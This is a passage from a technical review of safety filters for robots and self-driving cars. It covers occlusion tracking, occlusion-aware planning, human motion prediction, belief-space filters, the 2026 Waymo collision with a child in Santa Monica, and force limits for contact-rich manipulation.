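A filter that calculates the hidden region from the latest image alone has to assume that someone could be anywhere in it, even in space that was visibly empty a second ago. Tracking the region over time avoids this. At each step, the software expands the previous hidden region by the distance a person could have moved, adds the location of anyone who has just gone out of sight, and removes any space it can now see is empty.

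For example, a robot looks into a side corridor and sees that the first 10 m are empty. A trolley then blocks its view. Without tracking, the filter has to assume someone may be right behind the trolley, whereas with tracking it can assume anyone in the corridor started at least 10 m away. A person walking at 1.5 m/s would still be at least 7 m from the corner after two seconds. If the corridor is a dead end and the robot has seen that all of it is empty, nobody can be there.

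Earlier work that Nyberg and colleagues build on uses similar reasoning to bound the speeds of hidden vehicles. Suppose a row of trucks hides 30 m of road, both ends of that stretch have been in view for five seconds, and no vehicle has entered or left. Any vehicle inside has averaged less than 6 m/s, or it would have come out. The filter can then use a smaller reachable set than it would for a vehicle of unknown speed.

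Tracking hidden regions also keeps people in the filter's calculation after the sensors lose sight of them. A filter can normally treat the ground beneath a car as clear, because the sensors scanned that ground before the car rolled over it. That assumption failed when the Cruise taxi ran over the pedestrian. A filter that tracked the hidden region would have kept her in it and blocked the taxi from pulling over.

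### Planning for the next view

A filter that accounts for hidden traffic can still make a car drive badly if the planner ignores it. The planner keeps proposing full speed until the filter has to brake hard. Nyberg and colleagues therefore put the hidden region into the planner itself. Several times a second, their planner builds a tree of possible drives over the next five seconds:

1. It samples many speed profiles for the first stage of the drive.
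2. It discards any that would cause a collision if visible traffic moved as predicted and nobody emerged. This is the "hope" condition.
3. For each remaining profile, it works out what the car would be able to see at the end of that stage. It keeps the profile only if braking from there would avoid everything that visible and hidden vehicles could do. This is the "prepare" condition.
4. It keeps the cheapest profile in each of 32 speed bands, extends those by another stage and repeats the tests.
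5. The car begins the cheapest complete drive. If none is left, it carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the test in the previous cycle.

Step 3 reduces unnecessary slowing by accounting for the road the car will see as it advances. A planner that used only the present view would have to treat the whole later part of the drive as hidden, even though the car will have seen much of it before getting there. The planner can count on those future views without assuming they will show a clear road, because it keeps a way to stop if they do not.

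Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s with a target speed of 15 m/s. Its view of the road shrank from 50 m to 15 m near the top. The car could brake at 5 m/s² and replanned every 0.2 s. By the same stopping-distance calculation as before, it could stop within a 15 m view from about 11 m/s, but would need about 25 m to stop from 15 m/s. They ran each of three planners twice, once with an empty road beyond the crest and once with a stationary car there.

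The planner that ignored hidden traffic kept close to its target speed and could not stop for the stationary car. Adding a safety filter fixed that, but after about two seconds the filter triggered an emergency stop whether or not anything was ahead. When the road was empty, the car then accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again. The new planner slowed before the crest, so the filter did not need to intervene, and the car could still stop for the obstacle.

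This is a single scenario on a single lane, and Nyberg and colleagues give speed and acceleration curves without measuring how much time the method saves. Their guarantee also covers only hidden road users who obey traffic rules, because they use those rules to limit the reachable sets. If the designer includes a rule that pedestrians cross only at crossings, the guarantee does not cover a child who runs out between two cars.

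These filters also assume that the car correctly detects and tracks everything in its line of sight. If detection fails, tracking can prolong the error. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian standing in plain view beside a van. The software marks the spot as visible and empty and removes it from the hidden region. When the pedestrian steps behind the van, the filter may calculate that nobody could have got there yet. A laser beam that passes over a small child's head can cause the same error if the software marks all the ground below the beam as visible.

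Nyberg and colleagues suggest shrinking the field of view by a small margin, so that the software treats space near its edges as hidden. That would cover small errors in where the visible region ends, but not a pedestrian the detector misses in the middle of the image.

### How likely is a hidden person?

The set-based method treats a gap between two parked cars the same on a quiet road at night as outside a school at drop-off time. Wang and colleagues instead limit the probability of a collision with someone hidden. They point out that requiring certainty can leave a car unable to move until it has seen the entire hidden area.

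Their method applies the barrier condition to a probability. Let Ψ be the chance that the car stays safe over a chosen period, given what it can observe, and let ε be the acceptable risk. An action passes if

expected rate of change of Ψ ≥ −α(Ψ − (1 − ε)).

To estimate Ψ, the software simulates many drives from the same position and speed. Pedestrians may step out from hidden places, and the car brakes when it sees one. If 980 of 1,000 simulated drives end without a collision, Ψ is 0.98. With ε = 5% and α(h) = 0.5h, the filter lets Ψ fall by at most 0.015 per second.

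Wang and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, and report that it balanced safety and speed better than existing methods. But the probability is accurate only if the assumptions about how pedestrians behave are accurate. If the simulation has a child run out of a gap once in 10,000 passes, but outside a school it happens once in 100, the filter underestimates that danger by a factor of 100.

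In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) try to learn where hidden traffic is dangerous. They divide the road into squares 0.5 m wide and assign each a risk, which is higher where simulated traffic often passes and where a hidden vehicle's path would come close to the car's. Because recordings contain few near misses with hidden vehicles, a generative model creates more by steering simulated vehicles towards the car. A neural network then learns to predict the risk from the map and the visible area, and the planner penalises driving fast through risky squares.

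They compared planners on 100 scenes from Waymo's public driving data. Time to collision is how long the car has before it hits another road user if both carry on as they are:

| Planner | Average minimum time to collision | Frames under 3 s from collision | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden traffic | 3.59 s | 16.29 | 1.38 |
| Predicts hidden vehicles' paths | 4.32 s | 14.35 | 1.24 |
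| Speed limit from reachable sets | 4.37 s | 10.64 | 0.30 |
| Risk map, recorded data only | 4.91 s | 10.02 | 0.71 |
| Risk map with generated near misses | 7.72 s | 5.41 | 0.68 |

The generated near misses account for most of the improvement in time to collision. But the comparison doesn't show that risk maps are safer than reachable sets in general. The reachability planner used a simplified calculation and had by far the lowest risk score, which Jia and colleagues attribute to its cautious speeds. They don't report collisions or travel times. The risk-map planner treats risk as a penalty, not a constraint, so it can choose a dangerous speed if slowing down would incur a larger penalty. The generated hidden road users are vehicles in lanes, so the map has little basis for predicting a child between parked cars.

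BeyondSight, built by Papais and colleagues, tracks road users that the sensors detected earlier but can no longer detect. Many driving networks drop an object soon after it disappears, partly because the usual training data omit objects that the sensors can't detect. Papais and colleagues filled in the missing part of each object's path using the points where it disappeared and reappeared, or extended the path a short way if it never reappeared. They then trained a network to predict each object's position from its past motion and combine that prediction with the new images.

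On a detection score from 0 to 1, the original network scored 0 for hidden road users and BeyondSight scored 0.249. Training the original network on the new labels raised its score only to 0.021, so most of the gain came from the other changes. BeyondSight still did much worse on hidden road users than on visible ones, for which it scored 0.421. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell from 0.61 m to 0.54 m. In 600 samples where a hidden road user came close to the planned path, the collision rate fell from 0.163% to 0.08%, but both rates represent very few collisions.

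Papais and colleagues acknowledge that the memory can become outdated during a long occlusion, and that their reconstructed paths may miss sudden stops and turns. A remembered position is therefore a poor substitute for a reachable set, which allows for such stops and turns. The filter also has no remembered position for a person who has been out of sight from the start.

### The collision in Santa Monica

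On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, records that she ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off hours. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, describes the scene somewhat differently. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo car, which had no passengers, was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone, having left a 15 mph zone about 12 m earlier. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

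Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

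The comparison covers what happens after the child appears. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes the underlying research as a way to model response timing once a crash is imminent. The comparison doesn't show whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly. NHTSA is asking a similar question about whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around.

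A small reduction in speed could have made a large difference. Braking from 17 to 6 mph removes about as much energy as stopping from 15.9 mph, because 17² − 6² is about 15.9². If the girl had appeared at the same distance ahead, the same braking would therefore have stopped the car before it reached her had it been travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. She had also nearly crossed the car's path, since she came from its left and the car hit her near its right headlight, so it might have missed her if it had arrived slightly later.

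Under the limit for passing parked vehicles, if a child might run out at 3 m/s, 17 mph is safe only when the car's path is at least 2.2 m from the queue. The published accounts do not give the actual distance.

Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defended the car's speed in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. The comparison with typical drivers is fair, but it doesn't establish whether the limit was low enough for a street full of children and stopped cars.

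NHTSA's investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency asked Waymo, among other things, how its cars detect school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary account in March. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), published on 9 November, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but reports no outcome. By then, NHTSA had opened a separate inquiry into whether a software update had stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses.

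## Predicting what people will do

When a person is in plain view, the sensors give the filter their position, but the filter also needs a prediction of where they will be while the robot brakes. Suppose someone who can walk at up to 1.5 m/s is heading for a door. In two seconds they could be anywhere within 3 m of where they are now, a circle with an area of 28 m². Most likely, they will be 3 m closer to the door. The filter can keep the robot out of the whole circle, out of only the most likely path, or out of a region that stays narrow while the person keeps heading for the door and widens if they do anything else.

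### Every movement a body could make

Guarding against every possible movement suits robot arms, because an arm can stop in a fraction of a second and a person cannot get far in that time. Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, in *SaRA*, describe software that encloses each part of a person's body in a simple rounded shape and grows the shapes over time. If the sensors measure a joint at some position, then after t seconds its true position lies within a distance of

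δ + v_max·t,

where δ is the largest measurement error and v_max is the fastest the joint can move. The software then adds the thickness of the body part.

In the experiments, v_max was 2 m/s, the radius for a hand was 20.5 cm, and the measurement error δ was only 4 mm because the person wore motion-capture markers. The robot arm took 0.187 s on average to stop, after a delay of 0.01 s. The hand could reach anything within about 60 cm of its measured position during an average stop, or within 1.29 m during the longest one. With a camera that can be off by 10 cm, the designer would have to raise δ to 10 cm. If δ stayed at 4 mm, the hand could end up almost 10 cm outside the region meant to contain it.

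A second formula starts from the measured velocity and limits the acceleration. This gives a smaller region only if the arm stops within about 0.08 s. A third assumes the hand stays within arm's reach of the shoulder. The person's body lies inside all three regions, so a movement is safe if the robot stays clear of any one of them.

The shield built on these regions is a predictive safety filter that treats the person's reachable set as the obstacle. The arm takes its next short step only if it could then stop without touching that set. Thumm and Althoff put such a shield around a learned policy in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022). When Schepp and colleagues had a person punch towards a moving arm and lunge at it head first, the arm always stopped in time.

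Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) state in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that the proof assumes limits on measurement error, delay and human speed. If the speed limit is 2 m/s, a hand moving at 4 m/s would travel 39 cm further than assumed during the robot's average stopping time.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, try to shrink the regions. Their neural network predicts the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 s from camera images, and conformal prediction sets the size of the region around each. They compared two versions with the 2 m/s limit:

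| Region | Median volume | Volume exceeded in 5% of cases | Joint positions outside, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s limit | 0.686 m³ | 3.24 m³ | 5 |
| Separate bound for each joint and time | 0.090 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 160 |
| One bound for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 6.35 m³ | 1 |

The separate bounds make the median region 7.6 times smaller but miss 32 times as often. They also exceed their target miss rate of 100 per million. One likely reason is that the calibration recordings came from one person and the test recordings from another. The team removed every test movement faster than 2 m/s, so the figures exclude the movements the robot is most likely to mispredict.

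A failed prediction can cause harm only if the person is in the arm's path. The team replayed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated arm and calculated fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. In that simulation, the person was in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, the rate would be about 26 times as high for someone always in its path.

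### Widening the forecast after a surprise

A mobile robot has to look several seconds ahead, and by then the set of all possible positions can fill a room. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a probability model instead, and let its spread depend on how well it has been predicting. The model assumes that a person is walking to a known goal. It gives each possible step a probability proportional to

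e^(βQ),

where Q is minus the length of the shortest route that begins with that step. The number β measures confidence in the model. At β = 0 all steps are equally likely, while at a high β the person almost certainly takes the direct route.

Suppose the goal is 10 m away and the person can step 1 m forwards, backwards, left or right. The probability of a step to the left is about 3 in 100,000 with β = 10 and 25% with β = 0.05. If the robot considers only these two values and assigns a 99% probability to β = 10, seeing a single step to the left reduces that probability to 1%. The forecast then spreads in every direction and the robot keeps further away. About four steps straight towards the goal bring the probability of β = 10 back above 50%.

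Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance. It also reached its goal sooner than the versions with β fixed at 0.05 or 10, which both came closer to the person. When people turned towards an unknown goal, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one reached its goal several seconds sooner.

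The drone planned for a collision probability of at most 1%, but it used the risk at a path's most dangerous moment as its estimate for the whole path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. The forecast also widens only after the person has done something unexpected, so it is still narrow when the person takes the first surprising step.

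Other designs use confidence to set a hard boundary on what a person might do. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) keep every action whose probability exceeds a threshold and treat them all as equally possible. This helps when the robot expects a person to walk to one of two goals and the person walks straight between them. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) make the reachable set depend on the confidence value, so the robot can switch to a larger set as soon as confidence drops.

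Slow computation used to limit these methods to slow robots and one or two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulates many paths people might take in parallel on a graphics processor and updates the forecast 125 times a second. The robot moved among several people with different goals. One of its planners penalises a collision probability of 10% or more but does not forbid it.

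The confidence value reflects random perception errors but not constant ones, because the robot calculates each of the person's steps from successive measured positions. Random noise makes a steady walk look erratic, which lowers confidence and widens the forecast. A constant tracking error does not lower confidence, so the forecast stays narrow but is in the wrong place. CoCoNav's calibration also misses this kind of error.

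### Ruling out movements by inference

A belief-space safety filter goes further and removes whole classes of movement that it considers unlikely. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, introduced the method with a simulated car approaching someone who is crossing the road. The car does not know whether this is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The filter works as follows:

1. The designer lists the hypotheses and the velocities possible under each. Here a pedestrian can cross at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and a rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction.
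2. After each observation, the filter multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it fits the observed velocity, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
3. It sets aside any hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold, such as 20%, and guards only against velocities possible under the others.
4. It solves the Hamilton-Jacobi game with the adversary restricted to those velocities.

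The state in this game includes the probability of each hypothesis as well as the positions. The filter can therefore account for the information it will gain during the encounter, and can prepare to consider a hypothesis again if its probability rises.

For example, suppose the filter expects an average velocity of 0 from a pedestrian and 4 m/s from a rider, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s for both. The person is a rider moving at 1 m/s. Two observations lower the probability of "rider" from 50% to 12%, and the filter stops allowing for speeds above 2 m/s. If the rider then accelerates to 8 m/s, they cover 4 m in half a second, where the filter allowed for 1 m. The next observation restores the "rider" hypothesis, but the car may already have pulled out in front of them. No earlier warning was possible because 2 m/s fits both hypotheses equally well, and only higher speeds, which the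 filter had already ruled out, make "rider" more likely.

Tracking errors can produce the same result without deception. If the rider moves at 2.5 m/s but the tracker measures 1.5 m/s, four observations lower the probability of "rider" from 50% to 12%. Four correct measurements would have raised it to 88%.

The safety theorem therefore assumes what Hu, Zhang and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, which is that the person's next action is always possible under at least one hypothesis that the filter has kept. In a version of the problem small enough to solve accurately on a grid, the belief-space policy had no failures in 1,000 trials when this assumption held, and took 4.73 s on average, compared with 6.27 s for a worst-case policy. When the assumption did not hold, 3.3% of trials failed.

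The full version has 18 state variables: five for the car, two for the person's position, two for the probabilities of the types and nine for the probabilities of possible goals. That is too many for a grid, so the team used reinforcement learning to train neural networks. They used the same method to train an opponent that tries to make the car crash or leave the road. The opponent learned to alternate between pedestrian-like and rider-like movements, which kept the car's estimate of the opponent's type uncertain.

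The table gives the share of 1,000 trials that ended in failure, followed by the share in which the car did not finish safely within 10 s:

| Car's policy | Opponent that obeys the inference hypothesis | Opponent free to break it | Person walking to a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most likely hypothesis | 40.7%, 40.7% | 62.5%, 62.5% | 10.3%, 10.3% |
| Drops unlikely hypotheses, ignores future learning | 31.2%, 39.5% | 51.3%, 53.6% | 6.0%, 14.5% |
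| Guards against every hypothesis | 22.3%, 84.6% | 8.1%, 84.4% | 5.2%, 54.5% |
| Belief-space | 5.7%, 5.9% | 36.4%, 36.4% | 0.5%, 0.7% |

The belief-space policy was the safest and by far the most likely to finish against the simulated person walking to a goal. Its failure rate rose more than sixfold when the opponent could make movements that the inference had ruled out. The worst-case policy was much safer against that opponent, but it rarely got the car past the person in time.

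### Certifying where the inference is reliable

In June 2026, Hu proposed a way to certify such a filter without assuming that the inference is always right. The test used the same 18-variable simulation and a trained, deceptive opponent.

The direct way to test a filter is to sample starting states that it rates as safe, simulate each encounter and count the failures. With a required safety value of at least 0.1, 438 of 20,000 ten-second runs were unsafe. This certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34%, with at most a 1 in 100,000 chance that the certificate is wrong. The inference was wrong in 475 runs, and 338 of those were unsafe. In the 19,525 runs where the inference was right, 100 were unsafe, or about 0.5%.

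A designer could raise the certified rate by requiring a higher safety value everywhere, which shrinks the safe set. But even a required value of 0.7 raised the rate only to 98.7%, and it excluded many states where the filter worked well.

Hu's alternative, the Joint Inference-Safety Test (JIST), excludes states where the inference is likely to fail. Hu trained a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict whether the inference would hold throughout the run. On new examples, it rejected 4.67% of starts and misclassified 0.92%. Hu then sampled 20,000 starts that passed both the classifier and the original safety threshold of 0.1. This time 107 runs failed, giving a certified safety rate of at least 99.21%. The inference was wrong in 101 of the failed runs.

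For the same certified rate, JIST kept a larger safe set than the direct method and rejected far fewer starts. However, JIST only identifies where to trust the filter and does not make it safer. When a situation falls outside the trusted region, Hu suggests handing control to a driver or switching to a more cautious filter. Overall safety depends on that fallback, which the certificate does not cover. A driver who takes over when someone is already crossing may have little time to act.

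The certificate also applies only to one trained opponent and one distribution of starting states. Hu argues that a less aggressive person would usually cause fewer failures, but this is based on experiments and is not part of the proof. The 36.4% failure rate in the 2023 tests, which used other starting states, shows how much the result can depend on the opponent and the situation. Hu also notes that the method needs a good classifier and usually correct inferences. The simulation gave the filter exact positions, so the certified rate does not account for tracking error.

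### People who respond to the robot

Hu's proof assumes that the filter's actions do not change the distribution of encounters, but people react to a car that slows down or swerves. The belief-space policy uses these reactions to its advantage. In one run, the car steered left, the opponent reacted with a movement that showed it was a pedestrian, and the car then passed safely on the right.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study how such reactions undermine bounds calibrated on past errors. They update the robot's controller repeatedly, much as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrate a car's safety radius in stages. They also derive conditions under which the updates converge.

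Fisac and colleagues assume that people ignore the robot. They argue that this is cautious because people who do respond will tend to avoid a collision. That is often true, but a person can also step to the same side as the robot, as two people sometimes do when they meet in a corridor. The reachable sets used for robot arms avoid this problem because they rely on a limit on how fast a hand can move, which holds whatever the reason for the movement.

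A robot can also be too cautious if its forecasts ignore how people respond to it. If a pedestrian steps aside to let it pass, a confidence-aware forecast widens because the step was unexpected, so the robot may slow down just as the person makes room. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) proposes keeping a cautious navigation policy fixed and adding a learned correction based on an estimate of how strongly each pedestrian is responding to the robot. This could save time in a cooperative crowd, but if the estimate is wrong, the robot may expect someone who has not noticed it to step aside.

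## Contact, force and material properties in manipulation

Filters for robot arms usually treat contact as a failure, but preventing all contact would block tasks that require it, such as taking a screw from someone's palm or polishing metal. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) therefore defines safety in such tasks by limits on how large the force gets, how quickly it changes and how much it adds up to over time, with stricter limits for fragile surfaces.

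A force filter needs different information than a collision filter does. The force depends on the stiffness of whatever the robot touches, the mass of the arm and its load, where the robot touches the object, and whether contact has begun. To hold an object, the robot also needs to know the friction at its fingers. Cameras measure few of these directly.

### How hard the robot hits

Treat the robot as a mass m moving at speed v, and the hand it hits as a spring of stiffness k resting against a table. When the robot has compressed the spring by x, the spring pushes back with a force kx. At the greatest compression, the robot has stopped and the spring holds all its energy, so ½mv² = ½kx². This gives x = v√(m/k), and the peak force is

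F = kx = v√(mk).

With m = 2 kg, k = 75 kN/m and v = 0.25 m/s, the force is 97 N. Either doubling the stiffness or adding a 2 kg payload that the filter's model omits raises the force to 137 N.

A hand that is free to move experiences less force because it recoils. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) model this by replacing m with m·m_H/(m + m_H), where m_H is the mass of the body part. For a 0.6 kg hand, the force falls from 97 N to 47 N.

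The usual limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list its values, which the table compares with the force on a pinned body part at 0.25 m/s:

| Body part | Stiffness | Force limit | Estimated force |
|---|---|---|---|
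| Hand and fingers | 75 kN/m | 140 N | 97 N |
| Chest | 25 kN/m | 140 N | 56 N |
| Skull and forehead | 150 kN/m | 130 N | 137 N |
| Face | 75 kN/m | 65 N | 97 N |

The same robot movement is acceptable against a hand but not against a face. According to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), the force limit for the back of the hand doubles to 280 N during the first half second of contact. The robot could therefore hit a free hand at 1.5 m/s but a pinned one at only 0.36 m/s, so the filter needs to detect whether there is a table behind the hand.

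Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification lowers the force limit for a pinned body part but keeps the formula for a free one. For the hand, that formula would allow a speed of 0.75 m/s, at which the force on a pinned hand would be about 290 N, twice the limit.

### Where the limits come from

The limits are based on pain. *Pain threshold map*, published by the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), describes the main study, which involved about 100 volunteers. A machine slowly pressed a 14 mm square plunger against 29 points on the body until the volunteer pressed a button to report pain. According to DGUV, the study supplied both force and pressure limits. But Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, write that it supplied only the pressure limits, and that the limits for blunt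 contact were preliminary estimates from earlier literature.

Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers with a similar machine and a swinging pendulum. For the back of the hand, they propose limits of 150 N for slow pinching and 250 N for impacts, close to the existing limits. For the jaw muscle, they propose 40 N and 70 N. They set each limit at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, so about three-quarters of people would feel slight pain at that force. Early findings they cite suggest that bruising and swelling start at about three times the pain limits. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 adults, found that results varied considerably between studies because the contact conditions differed.

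Force alone is a poor guide if the robot holds a tool, because pressure also depends on the contact area. A force of 97 N produces an average pressure of 49 N/cm² over the plunger's 2 cm². The same force over 0.5 cm² produces 194 N/cm², which is above the 170 N/cm² that Behrens and colleagues propose for pinching the back of the hand.

### Sensing that contact has begun

In the 97 N example, the force peaks 8 ms after the first touch, so a sensor has very little time to help.

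A force sensor in the wrist measures the load on the gripper but does not detect contact with the elbow. In *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026), the software ends a simulated trial when three readings in a row exceed 30 N, so a single noisy reading does not end it. If a real sensor took a reading every 4 ms, the third one above 30 N would arrive 10 to 14 ms after contact, when the peak had passed. This rule could stop a sustained push but not soften the first impact.

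Joint torque measurements can reveal contact anywhere on the arm. The software calculates the torque that the arm's own weight and motion should produce, and attributes any difference from the measured torque to contact. The threshold for detecting contact must exceed the errors in that calculation. An unknown 0.5 kg load held 0.8 m from the shoulder adds about as much torque at the shoulder as a 5 N downward push on the gripper. Smoothing the signal delays it by about 6 ms for a steadily rising force and a simple 25 Hz low-pass filter.

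Touch-sensitive skin can detect lighter contacts because the arm's weight does not load it, and it can also show where the contact is. Its detection threshold depends on its noise, and its delay depends on how often the electronics read it. At 100 readings a second, the delay could be 10 ms. The skin also has to cover the part that makes contact, and a tool in the gripper usually has no skin.

A camera can warn of contact before it happens, but it measures position, not force. At 30 frames a second, the robot moves 8 mm between images, and pressing 1 mm too far into a surface with a stiffness of 75 kN/m adds 75 N. CompliantVLA-adaptor uses a vision-language model to choose how stiff the arm should be, but it updates that choice only about every half second, so the setting has to be right before contact.

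### Why contact breaks the barrier condition

Suppose a filter limits the force to 140 N with h = 140 − F. Before contact, F is zero and small movements do not change it, so the barrier condition allows any speed. After contact, each millimetre of compression adds 75 N. With α(h) = 10h, the condition limits the robot's forward speed to less than 2 cm/s at first touch. A robot arriving at 25 cm/s is moving at 13 times the allowed speed and cannot slow down instantly. A speed limit near the surface would prevent this, but the filter would need the surface's location.

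The ordinary barrier theorem does not cover this jump because it assumes that h and the robot's motion change smoothly. In *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026) smooth the contact model. In a rigid model, either the gap or the contact force is zero, so their product is always zero. They set the product to a small positive number, κ. The modelled force then starts to rise just before contact, so the filter can predict how an action will change the force.

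A smaller κ makes the model more realistic, but not always safer. In a simulation of a box touching a surface with a force limit of 0.25 N, only one of the four values tested, κ = 0.0001, kept the force within the limit, while both larger and smaller values exceeded it. Reducing κ made the force predictions more accurate, but it also changed the box's motion and could leave too little margin for the remaining error.

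Lee and colleagues choose κ by simulating many runs near the force limit, then add a fixed margin for forces that the filter underestimates. In simulations of four systems, this eliminated the violations that occurred with an ordinary barrier filter. How well the margin works depends on the runs used to choose it.

### Limiting force with uncertain stiffness

In *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment*, Kim and Sloth (2025) tested a force filter on a robot that polishes metal. The robot had to keep the force between upper and lower limits that changed as the tool passed over an edge. Their filter uses new measurements to narrow the range of possible values for stiffness and damping (resistance that grows with the speed of compression), much like the filter that estimated the grip of a wet floor.

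In Kim and Sloth's simulation, the true stiffness was 1,400 but the model used 1,000, and the true damping was seven times the model's value. They also gave the nominal controller a target force outside the limits. An ordinary filter broke the limits, while the new filter stayed within them and kept the polishing rate in the required range. The result was the same on a real UR10e arm polishing an aluminium plate. Narrowing the range reduced the filter's conservatism by about 48% in simulation and 30% on the real arm. Kim and Sloth show the forces as curves without giving a figure for the overshoot. They switched the filters on only once the force was within the limits, so the experiment did not test the first impact.

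In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a robot pick small objects from a person's palm, using a policy trained in simulation to avoid forces above 50 N. A policy trained only to reach the object exceeded that limit in 52% of simulated runs. The final policy exceeded it in 0.2% and completed 87% of its tasks. On the real robot, the team added a filter that limited the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 J. The force stayed below 10 N in all 360 trials with 12 people.

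The filter does not explain the low forces. If all 0.30 J went into compressing a pinned hand with a stiffness of 75 kN/m, the force would be √(2 × 75,000 × 0.30), or 212 N. Even a free hand could experience about 133 N. To guarantee no more than 50 N on a pinned hand, the energy limit would have to be about 0.017 J, one-eighteenth of the limit the team used. The low forces probably came from the policy's gentle approach, helped by participants whom the team had told to be cautious.

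The robot was also imprecise. In a separate test of 30 reaching movements, it ended within 1 cm of the target only half the time, and some participants moved their hands slightly to help it pick up the object. Mulkana and colleagues attribute the error partly to the filter, which suppressed small corrections near the target, and partly to differences between the simulation and the real robot.

### Grip, weight and fragile objects

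A gripper can drop an object by squeezing too little or damage it by squeezing too much. If two fingers each press with force N and the friction coefficient is μ, they can hold a weight of up to 2μN. A 0.25 kg box with μ = 0.5 needs about 2.5 N from each finger. If μ is 0.25, it needs 4.9 N. If the box cracks at 4 N and the filter has to allow for both values of μ, no grip force is certain to hold the box without cracking it.

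*Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (2026) describes a filter that enforces a minimum and a maximum force at each fingertip. The filter's optimisation always has a solution because it can stop manipulating the object. But the object can still slip if the designer set the minimum force for a surface rougher than the object's.

*Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of two arms handing over a box of unknown weight and friction. The safety filter first simulates the whole handover using the most likely values, then repeats only the riskiest moments for 2,304 combinations of weight and friction. Each combination gets a score, where 1 means the box is about to slip or a motor has reached its limit. The filter rejects the plan if the probability-weighted average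 score reaches 0.75 at any of those moments.

The filter rejected the first plan because the motor score was 0.78. Johansson and colleagues then narrowed the range of weights and frictions, as if the robot had tested the box with a small movement. The highest score fell to 0.37, and the filter accepted the plan. They did not simulate the test movement or provide a fallback. The average can hide a serious risk. If 30% of the possible boxes scored 1 and the rest scored 0.5, the plan would pass with an average of 0.65.

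A filter may add little if the policy has already learned to move cautiously. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a robot hand turned objects towards unfamiliar target positions with its palm facing down. The hand reached 28 to 42 of 50 targets per object without the filter and 19 to 39 with it. The only object it dropped was the wineglass, twice with the filter and twice without. The filter did make the hand safer when the researchers disturbed the objects.

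With soft materials, some filters limit force indirectly by limiting movement. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) keeps a surgical tool inside an ellipsoid so that it cannot pull the needle far enough to tear tissue. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calculates the deflection at which a soft robot would reach its force limit. Both approaches depend on the material's stiffness. For example, if the force limit is 2 N and the designer assumes a stiffness of 200 N/m, the filter allows 10 mm of movement, but that movement produces 4 N in tissue twice as stiff.

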